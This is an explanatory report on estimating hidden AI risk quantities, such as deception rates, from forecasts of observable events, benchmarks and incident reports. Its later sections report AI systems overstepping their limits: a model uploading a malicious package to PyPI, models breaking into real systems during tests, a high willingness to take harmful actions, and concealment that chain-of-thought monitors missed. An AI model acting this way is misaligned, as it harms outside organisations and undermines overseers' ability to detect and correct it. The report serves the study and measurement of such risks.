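# Inferring Hidden AI Risk Parameters from Forecasts of Observable Events

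## Hidden parameters, observable events and the models that connect them

Nobody can directly measure some of the quantities that matter most in judging the risks of advanced AI, such as how often an AI system deceives its overseers. Analysts can instead estimate them indirectly from forecasts. Forecasters give probabilities for events that anyone can check later, such as benchmark scores or reported incidents. An analyst then uses an explicit model of how the risk arises to infer the unmeasured quantities from those forecasts. Risk analysts developed this kind of inference for other subjects, and its use for AI is still mostly a proposal.

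Developers already make decisions that depend on these quantities. A company deciding whether to release a system, or how much access to give it internally, needs some view of how likely the system is to deceive its overseers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expresses its view in words. Its risk report of 14 August 2026 raised the rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment (an AI system acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such a rating cannot be calculated from a count of incidents. In its risk document on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had seen a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and, rarely, active obfuscation by earlier versions, but judged that this tendency did not imply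 a significantly elevated risk of serious harm. That judgment depends partly on how often the system misbehaves unnoticed and how well it can hide. Anthropic also judged that the model's deception capabilities were not strong enough to invalidate the evidence.

Even a well-documented incident leaves such questions open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, after repeatedly stating in its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes as it works) that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear signs in the environment that the internet was real, and judged the model's actions consistent with its knowing this. Its researchers then edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, and the model still took offensive actions. The upload is on record, but Anthropic had to infer what the model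 believed and how often it would do something similar elsewhere.

### Hidden parameters and propensities

A *hidden parameter* is a quantity in a risk model that nobody can determine from a single event. Many of the hidden parameters in AI risk are propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses *propensity* to mean a systematic tendency of an AI system to behave in a particular way. A propensity for deception is naturally expressed as a rate, the share of a specified set of tasks on which the system acts deceptively. This differs from a capability, because a system that can write a very convincing lie may almost never write one.

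Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treat a propensity as a number θ on a scale and estimate it from behaviour. More of a capability generally helps with a task, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15, so a very cautious system and a very reckless one both get the question wrong. Each task therefore has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the probability of success is high when θ lies between them:

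P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The constant a sets how sharply success falls at the limits, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. The estimate of θ is the value that makes the observed successes and failures across many tasks most probable. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, which is some evidence that θ reflects more than a score on one test. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), extends the approach to further traits and cites the EU's AI Code of Practice as one of the sources that recommend considering propensities.

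The four traits in the first study were a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a willingness to make claims about things one does not know. Deception is harder to measure this way, because the method needs someone to score each response correctly and a successful deception is one that the scorer misses. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of reporting a single rate, because it can mix up what a system tends to do with what it is able to do. The rate also depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark, so a deception rate of 1% means little unless the tasks are specified.

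### What counts as an observable

An *observable* is a quantity that a stated procedure will determine at a stated time. To test whether a question is clear enough to qualify, decision analysts imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact, past and future, but has no judgment. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without first asking what it means.

The question "Will AI systems be deceptive in 2028?" fails the clairvoyance test because even someone who could see the future would have to ask which systems, doing what, and what counts as deceptive. "Will Anthropic publish a report before 1 July 2027 that rates catastrophic misalignment risk higher than 'low'?" comes much closer to passing, though a careful question writer would also specify how the question resolves if Anthropic changes its rating scale.

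An observable must pass the clairvoyant's test, but its definition also requires a procedure that people can carry out, because a quantity can be well defined and still be hidden. A system's true deception rate is an example. Once someone has specified the tasks and defined a deceptive act, a clairvoyant could count every such act, but human overseers would miss the ones that no human noticed.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, show how much detail a forecasting question needs to leave no room for argument about its outcome. They ask whether training a given language model on a given dataset will increase a given failure, such as deception or sycophancy. For each failure, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with exactly one misaligned answer each, and they sample the model's answer to each question 20 times. The outcome is "yes" only if misaligned answers rise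 by a statistically significant amount and by more than the drift that harmless training produces in the same model.

The questions are precise, but Chen and colleagues call them a proxy for misaligned behaviour in open-ended use, and one of their experiments supports this caution. They used their forecasting method to flag training examples in UltraChat, a collection of chat data, and removed them. The resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but a separate audit of their behaviour in conversation found little advantage over keeping all the data. An analyst who wants to learn about deception from a multiple-choice score still needs some account of how the two are related.

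### A rate in the world and a person's uncertainty about it

Suppose an AI system acts deceptively on a share q of a fixed set of tasks, where q is either 1% or 10% (figures invented for illustration). The value of q is a property of the system. A person who does not know it might consider the two values equally likely, and those probabilities describe the person's uncertainty. More evidence can change the probabilities without changing the system. Retraining the system can also change q without anyone knowing.

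Forecasts over many tasks should use a distribution over q, because using only its average can give badly wrong answers. Suppose a person thinks q is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The average, 5.5%, is the right probability for this person to give for a deceptive act on a single upcoming task. Now take 100 tasks, and assume that, for a given q, a deceptive act on one task doesn't change the chance of one on another. The chance of seeing no deceptive acts is about 37% if q is 1% and about 0.003% if q is 10%, so the person should average the two and forecast roughly 18%. Using 5.5% for q instead gives about 0.35%, which is some fifty times too low.

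An observation is the settled value of an observable, while a forecast is a probability, or a whole distribution, that someone gives before the value is known. In the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built, the forecast is a number between 0 and 1 and the outcome is exactly 0 or 1. One of their measures of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over questions. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Before the outcome is known, a forecast is evidence about what the forecaster knows and how well they reason, and it is evidence about the AI system only through that knowledge and reasoning. If ten people have all read the same news story, their ten forecasts may not be ten independent pieces of evidence about the system.

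### Risk models

Here, a *risk model* is an explicit rule that gives the observables to expect for each setting of the hidden parameters. The term is often used more broadly. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as building scenarios that trace the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. They criticize published work on AI for mostly stopping at measuring capabilities, and argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace its output.

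*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller model. Both papers come mainly from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. For cyberattacks, the model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. With made-up figures of 100 attackers, five attempts each, a 2% success rate and $1 million in damage per success, the expected loss is $10 million a year. In the paper, experts instead give a most likely value and a range for each factor, and the analysts fit a distribution to each answer. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws from those distributions many times to produce a distribution of total harm.

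A much smaller risk model is enough to show how hidden parameters and observables fit together. Keep the AI system that acts deceptively on a share q of its tasks, either 1% or 10%. Let d be the share of those deceptive acts that its overseers detect, either 10% or 100%. The detected rate, meaning detected deceptive acts as a share of all tasks, is then

r = q × d

The model has four possible worlds and assumes that overseers raise no false alarms. Both q and d are hidden parameters because nobody can count the undetected acts, so nobody can work out what share of all acts was detected. The detected rate r can be an observable if someone specifies in advance which tasks to include, what reviewers will treat as a confirmed case and when the count closes.

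| Deception rate q | Share detected d | Detected rate r | Deceptive acts in 10,000 tasks | Detected acts in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Two of the worlds give r = 1%. In one, the system rarely deceives and the overseers catch every deceptive act. In the other, it deceives ten times as often and they catch one act in ten.

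### Running a risk model forwards and backwards

To run a risk model forwards, an analyst chooses values for the hidden parameters, or a distribution over them, and calculates what should happen. In the small example, the analyst starts with beliefs about q and d and calculates a distribution for r. Murray and colleagues run their model forwards, from expert estimates of each factor to a distribution of harm.

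The analyst can also run the model backwards, a step called *probabilistic inversion*. Forecasters say what they expect r to be, and the analyst looks for a distribution over q and d that would reproduce their forecasts when put through the same model. The forecasters need no opinion about q or d. Kraan and Bedford (2005), in *Probabilistic Inversion of Expert Judgments in the Quantification of Model Uncertainty*, argue that one can expect experts to assess observable quantities but not a model's abstract parameters, so an analyst needs a way to translate uncertainty about the quantities into uncertainty about the parameters. They suggest using the result in an uncertainty analysis or as the starting point for later updating on data.

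Two other procedures are also called working backwards. Engineers who use fault tree analysis, one of the techniques Touzet and colleagues review, start from an undesired event and trace the combinations of failures that could cause it. This helps them build a risk model but does not by itself give a distribution over the model's parameters. The estimate of θ described earlier is also inferred from events, but they have already happened, whereas probabilistic inversion uses forecasts of future events.

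The closest published example for misalignment comes from economics. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorised task. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a common loss that hits every firm becomes more likely. One hidden parameter is the weight an agent gives to the unauthorised task relative to profit. Pinter collected twelve assessments, three from each of four large language models. Most of them expressed this weight through a more concrete quantity, the share of capacity that agents would divert if there were no risk of a common loss. The language models also estimated the probability of a common loss if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would remain after one.

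Pinter calculated the parameters from those answers, then ran the economic model forwards again. In one assessment, Claude put diversion at 2% without common risk, and the chance of a common loss at 1% if diversion reached 10%. With the parameters these answers imply, diversion settles at about 2.01% and the chance of a common loss at about 0.2%. Across all twelve assessments, diversion ranged from about 1% to 6.6%. These results are weak evidence that real diversion would be low because, as Pinter acknowledges, low diversion was largely an input. The economic model then calculated how much the risk of a common loss adds to diversion, which was very little in these cases.

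Pinter calls the exercise exploratory. It differs from probabilistic inversion because the questions concerned a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms, so future events can't resolve them. The main calculation also used one central value from each answer, whereas an inversion would try to match the forecasters' whole distributions. No published study appears to have done such an inversion for a misalignment parameter.

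## Why direct questions about hidden parameters give poor answers

Probabilistic inversion estimates a hidden parameter indirectly. The direct approach is to ask knowledgeable people for the number, and researchers have tried this several times for AI risk. The argument against relying on the answers is that people interpret the question's terms differently, they get no feedback that would help them improve, their answers depend heavily on the question's wording, and no outcome can show whose answer was closest. If all four claims are true, an analyst has no good way to tell a well-informed answer from a guess.

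Much of the evidence concerns related quantities rather than propensities themselves. The best-known studies asked about human extinction or about when machines will outperform people. These are events, so the questions have definite answers, but most of the events are decades away, and nobody could collect a reward for correctly forecasting extinction.

### Different meanings for the same term

A team modelling the debate over AI risk judged that it could not yet usefully ask experts whether mesa-optimizers will emerge. A mesa-optimizer is, roughly, a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the goal its developers trained it on. Researchers dispute exactly what the term covers, so their answers would concern different claims. People who do not already worry about mesa-optimizers would also struggle to answer, which would bias the sample towards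 those who do. The team therefore first tried pile sorting, a method from anthropology in which people group cards bearing technical terms and explain their groupings aloud. By the time it described the method, the team had done only internal tests.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) shows the same difficulty with a more familiar idea. The study surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025 about 24 risks, including "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw other people's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. For misalignment, the average probability of catastrophic harm was about 17%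 if nobody adds new safeguards, and 9% if companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

The experts' written comments suggest that they interpreted the question differently. One counted a coding agent that deletes a table from a company's database as an AI system pursuing its own goal. Another imagined a highly capable system whose misalignment goes undetected until it can attack critical infrastructure. A third expected many narrow systems to cause smaller harms, and some doubted that AI has goals at all. "Catastrophic" was also broad, since more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy would each qualify. The 17% is an average over these interpretations and may not be a good estimate for any of them.

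Better definitions would help, but they may not be enough. Repeated rounds are used partly to remove disagreements that come from misread definitions. Saeri and colleagues supplied a definition, and 79% of the experts completed all three rounds, yet the comments still show different readings. Even when a definition makes clear what counts as a deceptive act, respondents may have no idea how often such acts happen.

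### No feedback to learn from

People who estimate how strongly future AI systems will tend to seek power don't get the feedback that lets election forecasters see within months how well they did and adjust. The most elaborate attempt to make up for this used argument instead.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The other 89 were experts in AI and other fields related to existential risk. Participants made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good explanations.

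Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a large gap between superforecasters and AI experts on AI risk. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, or cuts the population below 5,000, at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times higher. For 2030 the medians were 0.0001% and 0.02%, a factor of 200. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite payments for persuading others.

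Different views about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the probability of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. Superforecasters gave a median of 1% and experts 6%. Their original forecasts for extinction from AI were 0.225% and 2%, so the ratio between the groups fell only from about nine to six. When participants instead assumed an unprecedented jump in world output, the experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was still 1%. Only 23 experts answered, and the follow-up did not define extinction. Still, much of the disagreement seems to be about what happens once such systems exist, and most of the hidden parameters describe that period.

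For questions about years after 2030, the tournament replaced scoring against outcomes with *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. The hope is that the best way to predict what careful people will conclude is to work out the right answer. Participants who scored well tended to give lower risk estimates. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people.

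Those lower figures may not be more accurate. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and often discuss forecasts with each other, which could explain the result even if they have no special insight into AI. Reciprocal scoring gives people feedback about one another's opinions, so its value here depends on how accurate those opinions are.

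### Sensitivity to wording

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and asked different groups about two events that look nearly the same. Some forecast "high-level machine intelligence", reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labour", reached when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

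If occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should not come later than machine intelligence. Yet the survey answers put it 69 years later. For comparison, the date for machine intelligence moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, also puts full automation much later than machine intelligence, with a 50% chance only after 122 years.

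Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, and the phrasing of the questions alone may not explain it. People who got the automation question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Only the machine intelligence question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some people may also have read "occupation" as including physical work, or "automation" as requiring companies to adopt the machines. These differences could help explain the gap, but an analyst using either date would still have to know which explanation was right.

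A simpler change also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents gave years and 34 when they gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because they had no evidence that either was more accurate.

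Surveys are also harder to compare when they define the same abbreviation differently. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey, HLMI stands for *human-level* machine intelligence and means that machines can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker paid to do them. Grace and colleagues use HLMI for a much stronger condition, which covers every task.

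Estimates of small probabilities may depend even more on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, in another that used odds. The versions also showed people different example probabilities, so the odds format may not explain the whole difference. Someone who thinks extinction is "possible but very unlikely" may have no particular number in mind and pick one from the range the question suggests.

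In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one of its employees suggested that the wording effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the two groups' estimates of AI extinction risk differed only eightfold, so a wording effect thousands of times weaker than the one in the public survey could be as large as the disagreement that people want to interpret.

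Wording also affects answers to questions about observable events, but once the outcome is known, researchers can see which wording produced better forecasts.

### No outcome to score the answers

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against using such numbers in government. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use the frequency of similar past events. A scientist can use a trusted theory, as when physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts help to estimate the rate of large ones. Otherwise, a forecaster can point to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no useful set of similar events and no adequate theory, so the forecaster's track record is the only possible justification left.

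They then argue that a record on ordinary questions says little about skill with rare events. Suppose the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always gives the true probability p. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below a floor of ε = 1%. On an event with p below ε, G's Brier score is worse than F's by an expected

(ε − p)²

Averaged over all events, this is ε³/3, or about 0.0000003. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead.

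That figure depends on their assumption that F and G forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck in their scores cancels out, and a rough calculation gives about 80,000 questions. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 800 are enough. So overestimates of small risks are detectable in principle. The argument still holds, mainly because there aren't 800 settled questions that closely resemble extinction from AI, and there may be none at all for a hidden parameter.

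The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so the available outcomes don't favour either group.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on these forecasts, because governments owe the public a justification when they restrict what people may do, and a number without a method behind it does not provide one. They do not object to the forecasts as an academic exercise or as an aid to private decisions. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, replied that people make claims about the future anyway, and that a word such as "negligible" means different things to different readers. On this view, people who use numbers can see where they disagree and record how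 much each piece of news changes their view. The product manager also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a judgment about the same uncertain quantity.

One of the reply's examples is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The combined Metaculus forecast for an invasion before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and reached 70% on 11 February 2022, while commentators still disagreed. The invasion began on 24 February. This example is a good argument for stating probabilities, but the question had a clear answer within weeks, so it doesn't help in choosing between 0.38% and 3% for extinction by 2100. The two sides are fairly close on what to forecast. According to the reply, much of the value of forecasting comes from identifying events that would precede a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of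 AI milestones if the milestones are unambiguous and matter outside a benchmark.

### Splitting the question into steps

Perhaps the answers are poor because the questions are too big. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the risk from power-seeking AI into a series of steps, each conditional on the ones before it. His argument covers the period to 2070 and concerns "APS systems", meaning AI with advanced capabilities that makes plans and understands its strategic situation. Hadshar lists the first four steps with Carlsmith's probabilities. The last column gives a rough judgment of whether anyone could check each step.

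| Step | Probability | Product so far | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Largely |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | Partly |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% | No |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways with very large effects, such as $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | The damage, but less easily its cause |

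Two further steps, that the systems disempower nearly all of humanity and that this is an existential catastrophe, reduce the overall probability to about 5%.

The steps make the reasoning much easier to inspect, because a reader who disagrees with the 5% can find which step they dispute. But the third step compares how hard it would be to build two kinds of system, which no single event will reveal, so it is another direct question about a hidden quantity. Since the probabilities are multiplied, any proportional error in the third step's 40% produces the same proportional error in the total. Someone who puts this step at 4% and agrees with everything else gets about 0.5%.

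Splitting a question into a long chain of steps can also predetermine the answer. Suppose people who have no idea give 50% for each of six steps. If catastrophe requires all six, its implied probability is 1.6%. If the same people give 50% to each of six independent routes to catastrophe, any one of which is enough, the implied probability is 98.4%. Respondents estimating a chain must also assume at each step that the earlier steps have happened. This is hard, and they may forget to do it, which tends to make the total too low.

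A health economist's analysis of Carlsmith's steps shows how much the result can depend on how an analyst handles disagreement. The analysis used a survey that asked six questions of 42 people from online communities interested in existential risk. The analyst drew an answer to each question at random, often from different respondents, multiplied the six answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, because a single low answer is enough to make a product small. The analyst concluded that we probably live in a world where this particular risk is low.

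The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion treats disagreement between people as a set of possible worlds with known chances. Mixing answers from different respondents also discards any tendency for people who are optimistic about one step to be optimistic about the others. The result also depends on the type of average. The ordinary mean of the products was 9.65%. The analyst preferred the geometric mean of the odds, which gives much more weight to very low values, and got 1.6%. Removing outlying answers raised the 1.6% to about 7%. If the products were the risks in equally likely worlds, the ordinary mean would be the right probability to bet on, for the same reason that 5.5% was right for a single task in the earlier example of the deception rate q.

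The survey also did not record why respondents were uncertain, which an inversion needs. Two respondents might both answer 50% when asked whether safe systems will be much harder to build. One thinks the answer depends on many small engineering choices that could go either way. The other thinks it depends on a single fact about how training works, but has no idea what that fact is. Only the second should expect early experiments to be very informative. The direct question misses this difference, but their forecasts of those experiments could reveal it.

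### What direct questions may still capture

The best reason to keep asking experts directly about hidden parameters is that they may know things that no listed observable captures. A researcher who has spent years training models may have a sense of how often a fix for deceptive behaviour holds up, based on hundreds of small experiences that never became a benchmark or an incident report. The researcher can use that knowledge to answer a direct question, but may have no chance to use it on a list of forecasting questions, which covers only what its writer thought to include.

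The tournament gives this defence some support. A passage from its report, quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI, although the two groups disagreed widely about extinction. If an analyst used their nearly identical forecasts in the same risk model with the same starting distribution, the inversion would return nearly the same hidden parameters for both groups, and the results would not show their unresolved disagreement.

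The concerned group may have known something relevant that the 45 indicators missed. Or the groups may have started from different general views of how the world works. A later collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts traced many of their disagreements to such differences. An analyst can begin to separate these explanations by asking experts what they would expect to see if their number were right, and what would surprise them. Some answers will become new observables. If an expert can't name any, the direct estimate can still help set the starting distribution, but the analyst should label it as a judgment and test how much the final result depends on it.

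## Benchmarks, incidents and capability thresholds as evidence

An analyst who asks forecasters about observable events, rather than about risk directly, has to choose which events to ask about. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts can refine a risk estimate as evidence arrives from benchmarks, incidents and red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Forecasters can also predict when a developer will announce that its AI has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer has tied to extra precautions.

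Questions about benchmarks, incidents and capability thresholds can all pass the clairvoyance test if they are specific enough. But they give evidence about different hidden parameters, and any of their results can change even if the AI does not.

| Observable | A question with a definite answer | Hidden parameters it bears on | What can change the result while the AI stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
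| Benchmark score | What is the highest FrontierMath score that Epoch AI will list on 31 December 2027? | Capability and its rate of growth | Faulty problems, leaked answers, new test software |
| Incident count | How many break-ins by its models during tests in 2027 will Anthropic have reported by 30 June 2028? | Propensity, combined with the chances of detection and disclosure | A wider search, a new definition, a decision not to publish |
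| Capability threshold | Will Anthropic state in a public document before 1 July 2027 that one of its models could replace all its researchers? | Capability as the company judges it, and the company's caution | A revised policy, a new reading of old evidence |

### Benchmarks

Questions about benchmark scores need the least judgment to settle, provided they name the version of the test and who will run it. But a score can gradually stop measuring ability. SWE-bench Verified, a standard software engineering test from 2024, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model is given a description of a fault or missing feature and changes the code. It solves the problem if the new code passes tests that the model cannot see.

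OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail.

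That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Some models had also been exposed to the answers. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only its identification number.

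Faulty tests lower the score and leaked answers raise it, which makes it hard to work back from a score to ability. Let f be the share of faulty problems, c the chance that a model solves a sound problem, and m the chance that it passes a faulty one through memory or luck. Then

score = (1 − f)c + fm

With f at 16.4% and a score of 80.9%, c is about 97% if the model passes none of the faulty problems and 87% if it passes half of them. Memorization can also help with sound problems, so even c may overstate how well the model would do on new problems.

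OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the replacement's tasks are broken. Pass rates on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the best models must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix will pass.

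The software used to run a benchmark also changes. Epoch AI, a research group, runs 484 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and in February 2026 it substantially upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model works on a task. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A forecasting question that names only "SWE-bench Verified" doesn't specify which scaffold or set of problems will count.

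Even a flawless coding benchmark would provide little evidence about propensity. After Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, Anthropic built a test around a similar situation, a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three are highly capable systems, and nobody could have predicted this difference from their coding scores. In the small risk model, where the detected rate r is the deception rate q times the share detected d, a capability score is mainly evidence about d, because a more capable system may be better at hiding what it does.

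Tests of behaviour like this one provide evidence about propensity, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for the real world.

### Incidents

Incident reports describe what AI systems actually did, so they seem to be better evidence of propensity. But the number of reports depends heavily on who looks for them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's count of cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests rose from zero to four, although some of the break-ins had happened months earlier.

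According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

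The first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found no other cases as serious.

A question about how many such incidents Anthropic would report by 30 June 2026 would have resolved at zero, even though at least two had already happened. An analyst would therefore have been wrong to treat a correct forecast of zero as evidence of a low propensity.

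The number also depends on what counts as one incident. The four incidents cover seven runs, because four runs of the same test attacked the same company and were counted as one incident. They exclude a case that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model was meant to have internet access in that case. Depending on the counting rule, the total could be four, five or at least seven.

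Anthropic also changed how it classified these incidents. In July, it considered the first three closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and their reasoning suggested that they believed it. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the same incidents involved misalignment. The models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and they pursued their tasks recklessly. The company added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. A question about whether Anthropic had acknowledged a misalignment incident in its tests could therefore have had different answers in August and September, even though the three incidents were the same.

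An analyst can include some of this in the risk model. Let s be the share of detected acts that a developer discloses and classifies as deceptive. The reported rate is then

q × d × s

If developers search harder and d rises from 10% to 40%, reports quadruple with no change in q. The same arithmetic applies to misbehaviour other than deception, such as the break-ins, where Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Reports may also arrive in clusters, because one developer's disclosure can prompt another to search, as OpenAI's prompted Anthropic. In a risk model that treats every report as independent, such a cluster could look like a sudden rise in q.

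Whether an incident is detected can also depend on the model's behaviour. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the event. These monitors would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the one that most concerns the company, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

An incident rate also depends on the denominator. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Yet in the test that Anthropic built afterwards, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take harmful actions about 80% of the time. Both figures can be right because they cover different models and situations, and most of the 141,006 runs probably gave the model no reason to attack a real target. But an analyst who took one in 23,500 as the propensity would conclude that this behaviour was negligible.

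Public databases also depend on someone publicising the event. The AI Incident Database relies largely on submitted news reports, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers news articles automatically. Neither could have listed the January break-in before Anthropic found it. Growing press interest in AI can also raise their totals even if AI systems behave no worse. Deceptive behaviour in ordinary use is even harder for outsiders to count, because they cannot search developers' transcripts and mostly rely on what users notice and post.

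Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations, including scams and cyberattacks, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases are evidence about what people try to do with Claude, which matters for estimating misuse parameters, but they are much weaker evidence about Claude's own propensities. Anthropic also chose which cases to describe, so the number of cases is not an estimate of how much misuse there was.

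### Capability thresholds

Some capability thresholds are defined as a benchmark score above a stated level. Others require a judgment, so anyone can observe the announcement that a threshold has been reached, but perhaps not the capability itself.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would at baseline, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain.

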